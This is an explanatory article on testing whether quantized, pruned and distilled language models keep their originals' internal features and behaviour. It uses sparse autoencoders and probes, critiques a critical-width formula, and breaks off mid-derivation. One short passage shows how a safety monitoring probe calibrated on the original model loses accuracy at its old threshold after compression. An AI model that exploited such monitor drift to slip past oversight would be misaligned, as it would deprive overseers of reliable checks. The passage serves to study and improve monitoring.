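# Testing whether compressed models keep their original's features and behaviour

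## What compression changes, and four meanings of "preserved"

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or cheaper to run while keeping as much as possible of what it can do. Large language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. They are expensive to run, so developers routinely compress them, mostly in one of three ways. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Pruning sets some of those numbers to zero. The developer then tests the compressed model on a sample of text and a few benchmarks, and usually accepts it if its scores stay close to the original's.

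Many of the models people run are compressed. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined five years of download records from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. They found a fivefold rise in quantization and a new layer of intermediaries who take someone else's base model, quantize or adapt it, and publish the result. Researchers who study the inside of language models, meanwhile, mostly study the originals. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, points out that the internal features researchers use to reason about a model may no longer be the ones the deployed version uses. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) described pruning's effect on a model's internal features as still largely unexplored.

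Saying that compression "preserves" a model can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### Rounding, deleting and imitating

A weight is one of the numbers that a network learns in training. Developers usually keep weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and quantization moves them onto a much coarser grid: 256 values at 8 bits, 16 values at 4 bits. The simplest scheme is round-to-nearest. Duan applies it to one output channel at a time (the group of weights that together produce one output number) and sets the grid spacing $s$ by the largest weight in the group:

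$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a channel is 1.0 and the weight of interest is 0.20. At 8 bits the spacing is 1/127, so 0.20 lies 25.4 steps from zero, rounds to 25 steps, and comes back as 0.197. At 4 bits the spacing is 1/7. Now 0.20 is 1.4 steps from zero, rounds to one step, and comes back as 0.143, an error of 29%. Any weight in that channel smaller than about 0.07 becomes exactly zero. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the stored values more carefully than this, but they still have to fit them to a coarse grid.

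Pruning goes straight to the zeros. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Wanda, a more recent method, also takes account of how strong an input each weight acts on. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give its importance score as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

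where $X_j$ collects the values of input $j$ over a small calibration text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of norm 2 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1; Wanda would delete the 0.5.

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Trainers often soften these probabilities first by dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature". At temperature 2, a 90/10 split between two tokens becomes 75/25, so the student's training puts more weight on the teacher's less likely options. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, a small open research model, into five students this way. All kept the teacher's 24 layers, but most were narrower, down to an eighth of its width.

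A quantized or pruned model usually has the same layout as its original, so a tester can match the two networks number by number. A student is a separate network with its own weights. It may have fewer numbers per layer, and even when the count is the same, the tenth number in the student may not play the same role as the tenth number in the teacher.

### Hidden states and output scores

As a language model processes text, it holds a vector of numbers for each token at each layer: the hidden state. Each layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update (leaving out normalisation steps) in the form

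$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part transforms each token's vector separately. Compression changes the weights that compute both parts, so every later layer works from an altered sum. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

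Perplexity, the most common check on a compressed model, uses only one of those probabilities at each position, the one that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

KL divergence compares the two models' whole distributions with each other, whatever token came next. With $p_i$ for the original's probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ for the compressed model's,

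$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The result is in nats, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. A made-up case with a vocabulary of two tokens, "oui" and "non", shows how far the two measures can come apart:

| Position | Original (oui / non) | Compressed (oui / non) | Actual next token | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 | oui | 0.335 |
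| 2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | non | 0.092 |

The original model gave the two actual tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the compressed model gave them 0.4 and 0.4. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so both models have a perplexity of exactly 2.5. Equal perplexity means that gains and losses balanced out over the text, but the models' predictions still differ. At position 1, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335 nats, and the most likely token changes from "oui" in the original to "non" in the compressed model. The average KL divergence over both positions is 0.21 nats.

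### Superposition, and a dictionary for hidden states

We can't tell from output scores what the hidden state contains. Interpretability researchers work on the assumption that a hidden state is a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible hidden states and is active on a particular kind of input. One might be active on French, another on computer code. A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems far too few for everything a language model represents.

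Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can get round the limit through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They trained a tiny network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

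This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, along each neighbour's direction. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, its reading rises to 0.62 and begins to resemble a real activation. Such coincidences are rare when features are rarely active, and the network can filter out small false readings. Spaces with many dimensions can also hold far more features with little interference, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. How many features fit depends on the network's width and how rarely they fire, so a narrower student might lose some.

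As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, but so would other mechanisms.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard tool for pulling such overlapping features apart. It is a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply it to language models. In the notation that is now usual, the encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate hidden state $\hat{h}$:

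$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D z + b_D.$$

Each row of $W_E$ computes a score for one dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which switches those entries off. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction belonging to one entry, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries in proportion to their strength. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

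The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most entries to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Trainers usually hold the columns of $W_D$ at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match. Newer variants replace the penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

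An SAE is trained without labels for its entries, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Sarkar and Deka trained a dictionary of 32,768 entries on the 1,024-dimensional hidden states of Pythia-410M. An average token at the middle layer activated about 220 of them, so "a few active features" means few relative to the size of the dictionary.

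SAEs have quirks that matter for any test of compression, and one is absorption. If every input that triggers a narrow feature also belongs to a broad one, the training loss rewards an SAE for letting the narrow entry represent both, so the broad entry doesn't activate on those inputs. A "French" entry might fail to activate on a French legal phrase because a "French legal phrase" entry already covers it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore warn against reading an inactive entry as missing information. Some parts of the network may not need an SAE dictionary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

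### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. It is a simple classifier that predicts the property from hidden states:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $g$ turns the score into a probability. The language model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, on labelled examples. Sarkar and Deka's procedure is typical. For each of six concepts, "is this French?" among them, they collected 2,000 passages with the property and 2,000 without it. They ran each passage through the model, took the hidden states at layer 12, averaged them over the passage, and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the examples. The remaining 20% gave the accuracy. They then fitted new probes on the students' hidden states and compared the scores.

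High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues treat a successful probe as a hypothesis to test further. Averaging over tokens also affects what a probe can detect. A concept present throughout a passage shows up clearly in the mean, while a feature that fires on three tokens out of two hundred nearly disappears.

### Four claims in one word

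French court judgments introduce the court's actual decision with the words "par ces motifs" ("on these grounds"). Suppose an original model has a feature that fires on this phrase and a few similar ones, and almost nowhere else. "French text" is a broad concept; "French legal formula" is a narrow feature. After compression, somebody reports that the model's handling of French is preserved. That could mean any of the following:

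- some linear readout still recovers the concept "French text" from the hidden states;
- the legal-formula feature is active on the same inputs as before;
- the feature still has the same effect on the output;
- the model gives the same answers.

A readout can survive heavy losses because a French passage contains so much evidence that it is French. Suppose a typical French passage activates 40 features that seldom fire on other languages, and the probe adds one point for each and classifies a passage as French at 10 points or more. If compression removes the legal-formula feature, the score drops only from 40 to 39. If it removes half of the French features, the score is still about 20. The readout is even more likely to survive if a tester fits a new probe to the compressed model, since that probe can use whatever evidence remains.

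The test set would not expose the loss either. If the formula occurs in one French passage in 200, then about two of the 400 French passages in a held-out set like Sarkar and Deka's contain it. Even if the probe got both wrong, accuracy over the 800 passages would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. Sarkar and Deka similarly explain why broad concepts survive in their students. They say that hundreds of SAE features support a domain such as French text, and enough of the important ones remain. This is plausible, but they inferred the number of lost features from a mathematical formula and did not check the features one by one.

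Duan's method can check whether the legal-formula feature is still active on the same inputs. It runs both models on identical tokens, reads both sets of hidden states with one fixed dictionary (an SAE trained on the original and applied unchanged), and correlates each feature's activation before and after compression. A feature survives if the correlation clears a chosen threshold. The compressed model can fail this test even while the French probe stays near its old accuracy, because the feature may stop activating on "par ces motifs", start activating on legal English, or activate only intermittently.

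This kind of evidence has two limitations. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that fires on exactly the same tokens at half its original strength still scores a perfect 1. A fixed dictionary also tests for each feature only in its original direction. If compression has changed that direction, the encoder may miss information that is still in the model and that later layers can still detect. A low score therefore means that the feature wasn't found in its original direction, but it may still be present.

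Measuring a feature's effect on the output requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires on certain apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the hidden state, the token whose score fell most was "s", as expected of a feature that helps the model write "let's" or a possessive. The equivalent test for the legal formula removes that feature in both models and compares how far the probability of a word like "rejette" ("dismisses") drops. The feature might fire perfectly in the compressed model and still affect the output less, because compression has also altered the later layers that respond to it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must both predict a concept's presence and be causally relevant to it. Compression can preserve one of these properties without the other, so it is worth testing them separately.

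A compressed model can give "the same answers" as its original to different degrees. Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly may still differ on as many as 40 of them, with one right and the other wrong. The result also depends on which questions are asked. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, reports that a Wanda-pruned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 retained 84% of the original's performance on knowledge benchmarks but 40% on reasoning. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. In the French example, a compressed model might likewise end its judgments with a correct "par ces motifs" but be unable to explain the phrase.

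Matching answers do not show that two models reach them in the same way. In image recognition, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared quantized classifiers with their originals using heatmaps that mark which parts of a picture drove a decision. Accuracy mostly held up, but the heatmaps could change substantially, and for one network at 4 bits one of the two heatmap methods broke down completely. The tests covered only convolutional networks, and heatmaps are a rough guide to reasons, so this is only an analogy for language models. Matching features do not guarantee matching behaviour either. An SAE never reconstructs a hidden state perfectly, so two models could agree on every dictionary feature and still differ in the remainder, which also affects the output.

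### What a deployed model has to keep

Which claim matters depends on how the compressed model will be used. A company that only wants the same service for less money needs only the answers to be preserved. An auditor who has inspected the original's features, and wants the findings to hold for the version on sale, needs those features to be active on the same inputs and to have the same effects. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) describes two further uses, both of which rely on tools computed from the original's weights even though "4-bit serving is standard". One is steering, where an operator adds a direction to the hidden states to shift the model's behaviour, which works only if the direction has the same effect in the compressed model.

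The other is monitoring, where a probe checks a deployed model for some property, such as a harmful request. Concepts tend to stay decodable, but monitoring needs more than that, because it uses one particular probe and alarm threshold, both fixed on the original model. Varshney demonstrated the difference with artificial data. Shifting every score by the same amount kept the ranking of examples the same, so a ranking-based measure of probe quality did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, not far above guessing. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37% of the loss when the signal had instead weakened relative to the noise.

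## How many features a narrower student can hold

A narrower student should run out of room for features sooner than its teacher. Sarkar and Deka tried to quantify this limit. In their account, a student's width (how many numbers its hidden state contains) determines how many of the teacher's features it can carry. It permanently loses the rest, so its distillation loss can't fall below a certain level however much it is trained. If they are right, a developer could inspect the teacher, choose a width, and know before training roughly how much the student will lack. The general idea is reasonable and a toy experiment supports it, but the numbers for a real language model are much less certain.

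### The minimum-width argument

The argument holds only if features are sparse, the student keeps the most important ones, and its hidden layer is the narrowest point information must pass through.

Sparsity is what makes packing possible. Write $\alpha$ for the share of tokens on which a typical feature is inactive, so that $1-\alpha$ is its firing rate. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. If the long list has $n$ entries and at most $k$ of them are nonzero, the number of measurements needed grows as $k \ln(n/k)$, up to a constant factor. Elhage and colleagues had already applied this result to superposition, with the hidden state as the list of measurements. A model with $F$ features has about $k = (1-\alpha)F$ of them active at once. Setting the constant to 1, the width it needs is

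$$d^* = (1-\alpha)\,F \,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha} = \frac{F}{g(\alpha)}, \qquad g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $g(\alpha)$ is the number of features that fit per dimension, and $d^*$ is the critical width, below which the student can't hold all the features. About 4.3 features fit per dimension at $\alpha = 0.9$, about 21.7 at 0.99, and about 145 at 0.999.

The premise about importance determines what goes. Sarkar and Deka rank the teacher's features by importance and assume that a student of width $d_S$ keeps the top $F_S = \lfloor d_S \cdot g(\alpha) \rfloor$ and drops the rest. The bottleneck premise makes the loss permanent. They appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: once a signal has lost information about its source, no later processing of that signal can restore it. Adding up the dropped features gives the floor,

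$$L^*(d_S) = \sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i \cdot \mathbb{E}[x_i^2],$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$ its average squared activation.

Take ten features, each active on 20% of inputs, with importances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. Since $g(0.8)$ is 3.1, a student of width 2 holds six features and drops four, whose importances sum to 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.479. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared activation is 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067, and the floor is about 0.032. A student of width 4 has room for twelve features, so it can hold all ten and its floor is zero.

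### The toy network and the five students

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are known because the experimenter chooses them. They used 10, 20 or 40 features, teachers of width 3, 5, 8 or 10, and sparsities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. For each of the 48 configurations, they trained students at every width from 1 up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds. Predicted and measured floors correlated at 0.93. A simpler formula that allows only one feature per dimension did slightly worse than always predicting the average floor ($R^2 = -0.04$). This suggests that, in this network at least, superposition strongly affects how much a narrow student loses.

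It is harder to tell how accurate the predictions were. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, but the results section gives "MAPE = 93.9%", and MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error. If the true floor is 0.100, a prediction of 0.106 is 94% accurate, while a prediction of 0.194 has a 94% error. The "MAPE" label is probably a mistake, because the accompanying charts also show high accuracy. The correlation of 0.93 can't be used to check this, since it would stay the same if every prediction were doubled.

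The comparison also has 140 points, exactly the number of cases where the formula predicts a floor above zero. Only four of those points have a sparsity of 0.99, all from width-1 students with 40 features. The 100% accuracy that Sarkar and Deka report at that sparsity is therefore little evidence of how well the formula predicts the *size* of a floor. They also say that the formula overestimates floors and gives an upper bound, but their theorem is a lower bound, which no student should be able to beat. They may mean the one-feature-per-dimension version.

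Applying the formula to Pythia-410M requires the model's feature count and sparsity. Both were measured with SAEs trained on its hidden states at layers 8, 12 and 16, using 300 million tokens of text. Every dictionary entry that fired on more than one token in 100,000 counted as a feature. Layer 12 had 28,665 features, of which 218.3 were active on an average token, a firing rate of 0.0076. This makes $\alpha$ about 0.992, so each dimension holds 26.9 features and the critical width is 1,065. The critical widths for layers 8 and 16 are 1,147 and 1,186. All three exceed the teacher's own width of 1,024.

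They then distilled the teacher into the five students at temperature 2 for 30,000 steps. Each student's floor is its average loss over the last tenth of training.

| Student width | Parameters | Features held | Features dropped | Predicted floor (activation units) | Measured floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18M | 3,446 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45M | 6,892 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
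| 512 | 127M | 13,784 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247M | 20,676 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405M | 27,568 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

By this count, the narrowest student drops 88% of the teacher's features, but linear probes can still detect six broad concepts in its hidden states. Sarkar and Deka say the predicted floors are small because importance is unevenly distributed across features. They measured importance by average squared activation, and about 20 features dominate the total. The values drop sharply around rank 3,000, so most of the 25,219 dropped features contribute almost nothing.

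Wider students did better, as predicted, but the predicted and measured columns are in different units and have different shapes. The predicted floor almost vanishes by width 1,024 and the measured one does not. Sarkar and Deka reconcile them with a straight line,

$$L_{\text{observed}} = C \cdot L^* + B,$$

in which $C$ converts activation units into nats and $B$ is a baseline that they attribute to the architecture and treat as independent of width. The best fit has $C = 8.97$ and $B = 0.623$, with an $R^2$ of 0.993. They also read $B$ directly from the student of width 1,024, which gives 0.586. On that reading, 56% of the narrowest student's loss is geometric (due to lost features) and the rest is baseline, while at width 768 the geometric part is only 10%. Their practical advice follows: once a student's loss is near $B$, making it wider won't help.

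This method of predicting distillation results uses $C$ and $B$, which both came from the distillation runs, so the abstract isn't quite right to describe it as working "from SAE measurements alone".

### The baseline is probably unfinished training

The student of width 1,024 has the same depth, vocabulary and layer sizes as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights into it would bring its KL divergence from the teacher to zero. The 0.586 nats it reached therefore reflects how far training got, rather than a limit imposed by width or architecture.

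Training was short, at about 490 million tokens (30,000 steps of 32 passages, each 512 tokens long). That is 27 tokens per parameter for the student of width 128 and 1.2 for the student of width 1,024. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites about 20 tokens per parameter as the usual rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently in ordinary training. (The paper doesn't count embedding parameters. Leaving them out here would change these ratios but not the contrast.) The widest student, which supplies the baseline, had by far the least training for its size.

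Sarkar and Deka give two pieces of evidence that the floors are real. At width 128, two runs with different random seeds ended within 0.24% of each other, and extending training to 40,000 steps lowered the floor by only 2.8%. Agreement between seeds shows that the procedure is repeatable, but two runs that both stop too early will also agree. The longer run is better evidence, but it covers only the narrowest student, which already had the most training for its size. The flattening of the loss curves isn't decisive either, because the learning rate was scheduled to shrink towards the end of training, which flattens a curve whether or not the student could still improve.

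Busbridge and colleagues give a better idea of what to expect. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a law of the form

$$L_S = L_T + r\left(\frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}\right)^{c}.$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, $N$ is the student's parameter count, $D$ is the number of tokens it trained on, and $r$ depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student. The other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited tokens, the $b$ term vanishes but the $a$ term remains, so a small student keeps a gap that more data can't close. This part supports Sarkar and Deka. But with tokens fixed at 490 million, the $b$ term also remains and would leave a gap even for an enormous student. The law therefore predicts a baseline like theirs for short training runs. We can't use it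 to work out how much of the 0.586 comes from each cause, because it describes loss on text rather than KL divergence from the teacher, and counts parameters rather than width.

The five floors also aren't evidence for the SAE-based formula in particular. Sarkar and Deka fit a second curve to them, using only the students' widths, and it fits better. Least-squares fits of two even simpler curves to the same five numbers are below for comparison.

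| Curve | Uses SAE data | $R^2$ | Level at unlimited width (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.97 \times$ predicted floor $+\ 0.623$ | yes | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| $11.6 \times \text{width}^{-0.47} + 0.13$ | no | 0.998 | 0.13 |
| $a + b/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ | no | 0.998 | 0.18 |
| $a + b/\text{width}$ | no | 0.979 | 0.52 |

Almost any smooth falling curve with two or three adjustable numbers will pass close to five smoothly falling points, but the curves differ widely in what else they imply. For the student of width 1,024, the SAE-based line attributes almost none of the loss to width, while Sarkar and Deka's second curve attributes about 0.45 nats to it. Training a student of width 2,048 in the same way would help to distinguish them, because the second curve predicts a floor of 0.45 nats and the SAE-based line predicts about 0.6. Training the student of width 1,024 for ten times as long would test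 the baseline more directly.

### Where the critical width comes from

The figure of 1,065 looks like a property of Pythia-410M. A little algebra shows how much of it comes from the SAE. With $k$ for the average number of active features, the critical width is

$$d^* = k \,\ln\frac{F}{k} = 218.3 \times \ln\frac{28{,}665}{218.3} \approx 1{,}065.$$

The critical width depends mostly on $k$, because the total number of features $F$ enters only through a logarithm. Doubling $F$ would raise the critical width to 1,216, while doubling $k$ would raise it to 1,827. $k$ depends on the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, and Sarkar and Deka used only one value of $\lambda$. For layer 8, they also report about 7,400 active features in the text but 234.9 in the table. The larger figure would put the critical width there at roughly 10,600 instead of 1,147.

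The feature count has a similar problem. The dictionary had 32,768 entries, and 87% were in use at layer 12 (95% at layer 8). With so many in use, the count may mostly reflect the dictionary's size. If a dictionary twice as large had the same share of entries in use and the same number active per token, the student of width 128 would drop about 51,000 features instead of 25,219. The percentage dropped would hardly change, from 88% to just under 90%, because it depends only on the ratio of the student's width to the critical width. Sarkar and Deka list the single dictionary size among their limitations.

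The number of features active per token might also change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, if the true features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every hidden state perfectly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. Real SAEs don't describe hidden states perfectly, and the result concerns the worst inputs, not the average. Still, it suggests that $F$ and $k$ are partly determined by the same choice of how finely to divide up the hidden state.

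A critical width above 1,024 is also odd, because it implies that the teacher has no room for 1,097 of its own features. The SAE computed all of those features from the teacher's 1,024-dimensional hidden states. Either they are real features that the teacher holds, and the formula's limit is too low, or they are artefacts of the dictionary, and the count is too high. Sarkar and Deka interpret the result as measuring how much the teacher relies on superposition. But under their theorem, features beyond the limit are lost, and that must apply to the teacher as well as to students.

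The formula is only an approximation for sparse features. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, where every feature is always active, the logarithm approaches zero and $g(\alpha)$ grows without limit. Sarkar and Deka list the correct value there, 1, but their formula doesn't produce it. The minimum of $g$ is about 2.72, near $\alpha = 0.63$, and below that sparsity the formula wrongly implies that more features fit as they become active more often. These errors matter little at $\alpha = 0.992$, but the constant factor does matter. Elhage and colleagues leave it unspecified, and if it were 2 instead of 1, the critical width would double to 2,130. Their own toy network, given two dimensions and five features that were each absent 80% of the time, stored four of them, while the formula allows six.

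Using one average firing rate for every feature is also a problem, because ranking features by average squared activation favours those that fire often. The features a student keeps therefore probably fire more often than average and need more dimensions. In the extreme case, all 218 features active on a typical token would be among the top 3,446. The student would then need 218.3 × ln(3,446/218.3), or about 600 dimensions, but it has 128.

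### What counts as holding a feature

Compressed sensing limits assume a decoder that searches for the sparsest list of features consistent with the measurements. A neural network layer only takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinearity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if a weighted sum has to recover every feature to within a fixed error, on every allowed combination of active features, the width must grow almost as $k^2$ rather than $k$. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity doesn't help much. Real networks may therefore hold fewer features than Sarkar and Deka's formula allows. However, the proof of the lower bound only works when $k$ is small compared with $F$, and Pythia's 218 active features are too many, so it doesn't give a corrected critical width.

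However, a student doesn't have to read every feature correctly on every possible input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example in which two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A decoder with a ReLU reads both correctly unless they are active together, so its average accuracy approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The number of features that fit therefore depends on the decoder, the inputs and the error one accepts. Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities that researchers call capacity.

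They also point out that width limits how much a hidden state can hold only if its numbers have limited precision. This weakens the appeal to the data processing inequality, which applies only once information has been lost. Specifying which 218 of 28,665 features are active takes about 1,850 bits, and 128 numbers with 65,536 distinguishable values each could carry 2,048 bits. No ordinary network could read such a code, so the practical limit comes from noise and from how later layers read the hidden state, neither of which the theorem models.

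The bottleneck premise also assumes that everything in the network passes through a single hidden state. A language model has one hidden state per token at every layer, and later layers can use information from earlier tokens. A student that doesn't represent "this is a French legal formula" at layer 12 might still compute that feature at layer 16 from the words themselves. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they haven't proved the extension to many layers.

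A narrower student also has fewer weights for computing features, and this may matter more than the limit on storage. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of logical tasks, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, even though they could store exponentially many. Cutting the width from 1,024 to 128 reduces this ceiling about 45-fold, but reduces Sarkar and Deka's storage limit only eightfold. Adler and Shavit present the result as a limit on how far anyone can distil a model. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the proof concerns a network design that must be able to carry out every task in a large family, while a student has to imitate only one teacher.

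### Dropped features or blurred ones

Sarkar and Deka's floor depends on the student keeping the 3,446 most important features in full and losing the rest entirely. They cite *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which found that limited capacity is best allocated according to features' importance. But that study doesn't support such a sharp cutoff when features are sparse.

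Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's direction. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. Each of the five features in the pentagon scores 0.4, and the five scores add up to the two dimensions available. In general the total can't exceed the width. Training should give each feature more capacity until the next bit of room would reduce the loss more if another feature had it. In the small network that they solved exactly, this gives three outcomes. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share.

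How many features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, no features share, so each one either gets its own dimension or is dropped. Sparse features have a much higher kurtosis. For example, a feature that is zero on 99% of inputs and otherwise plus or minus 1 has a kurtosis of 100. At that level, a feature can be about fifty times less important than one with its own dimension and still get part of a dimension. In a narrower network, a feature must be more important to be represented, so some of the least important features disappear, but many others only get a smaller share.

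In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks in two regimes. Under weak superposition, the network stores the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest. Its loss is the sum over ignored features, which is essentially the formula that Sarkar and Deka use. Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, but their directions overlap. The formula predicts a loss of almost zero in this regime, but the actual loss is well above zero. It falls in proportion to 1/width because the average squared overlap between directions does.

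Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, including Pythia, and concluded that all four are in the strong regime. Squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91. The evidence is indirect, because they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps in the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores. As Shi and colleagues note, this doesn't establish what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The models were also trained on text, not distilled from a larger model. But the result directly challenges the idea that a narrow Pythia student simply lacks 25,219 features.

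Interference between features can do as much damage as dropping them. Suppose 218 features are active at strength 1 and point in random directions. Their combined interference along the direction of an inactive feature is typically about $\sqrt{218/1024} \approx 0.46$ in a model of width 1,024. At width 128 it is about $\sqrt{218/128} \approx 1.3$, which is more than the feature itself would produce when active. Training can find directions that interfere less than random ones, especially for features that often occur together. But a simple readout of a rare feature in the narrow student might still be almost useless, even though the feature has its own direction.

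The two accounts predict different things for an individual feature, such as the one for "par ces motifs". If students drop features, it should stay intact as width shrinks until it vanishes at a particular width, with less important features vanishing earlier. If students blur features, it should get steadily noisier, along with thousands of others. Distillation floors can't distinguish these patterns because they add up the effects of all features. Sarkar and Deka say the next step is to look for the first pattern, "staircase dropout", in individual features.

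## Whether matching a teacher's outputs matches its internal representations

Even a student with room for all its teacher's features might not acquire them. Standard distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's output probabilities, so any resemblance between their hidden states is a side effect. A theorem shows that if the output probabilities match exactly, the final-layer hidden states must also match, apart from a change of coordinates. But this guarantee can fail completely when the probabilities only nearly match, as in any real distillation.

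### When the outputs are identical

Let $f(x)$ be the final hidden state after a text $x$, a vector of $m$ numbers. The model also has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The raw score of a token, called its logit, is the dot product of the two, and the model turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

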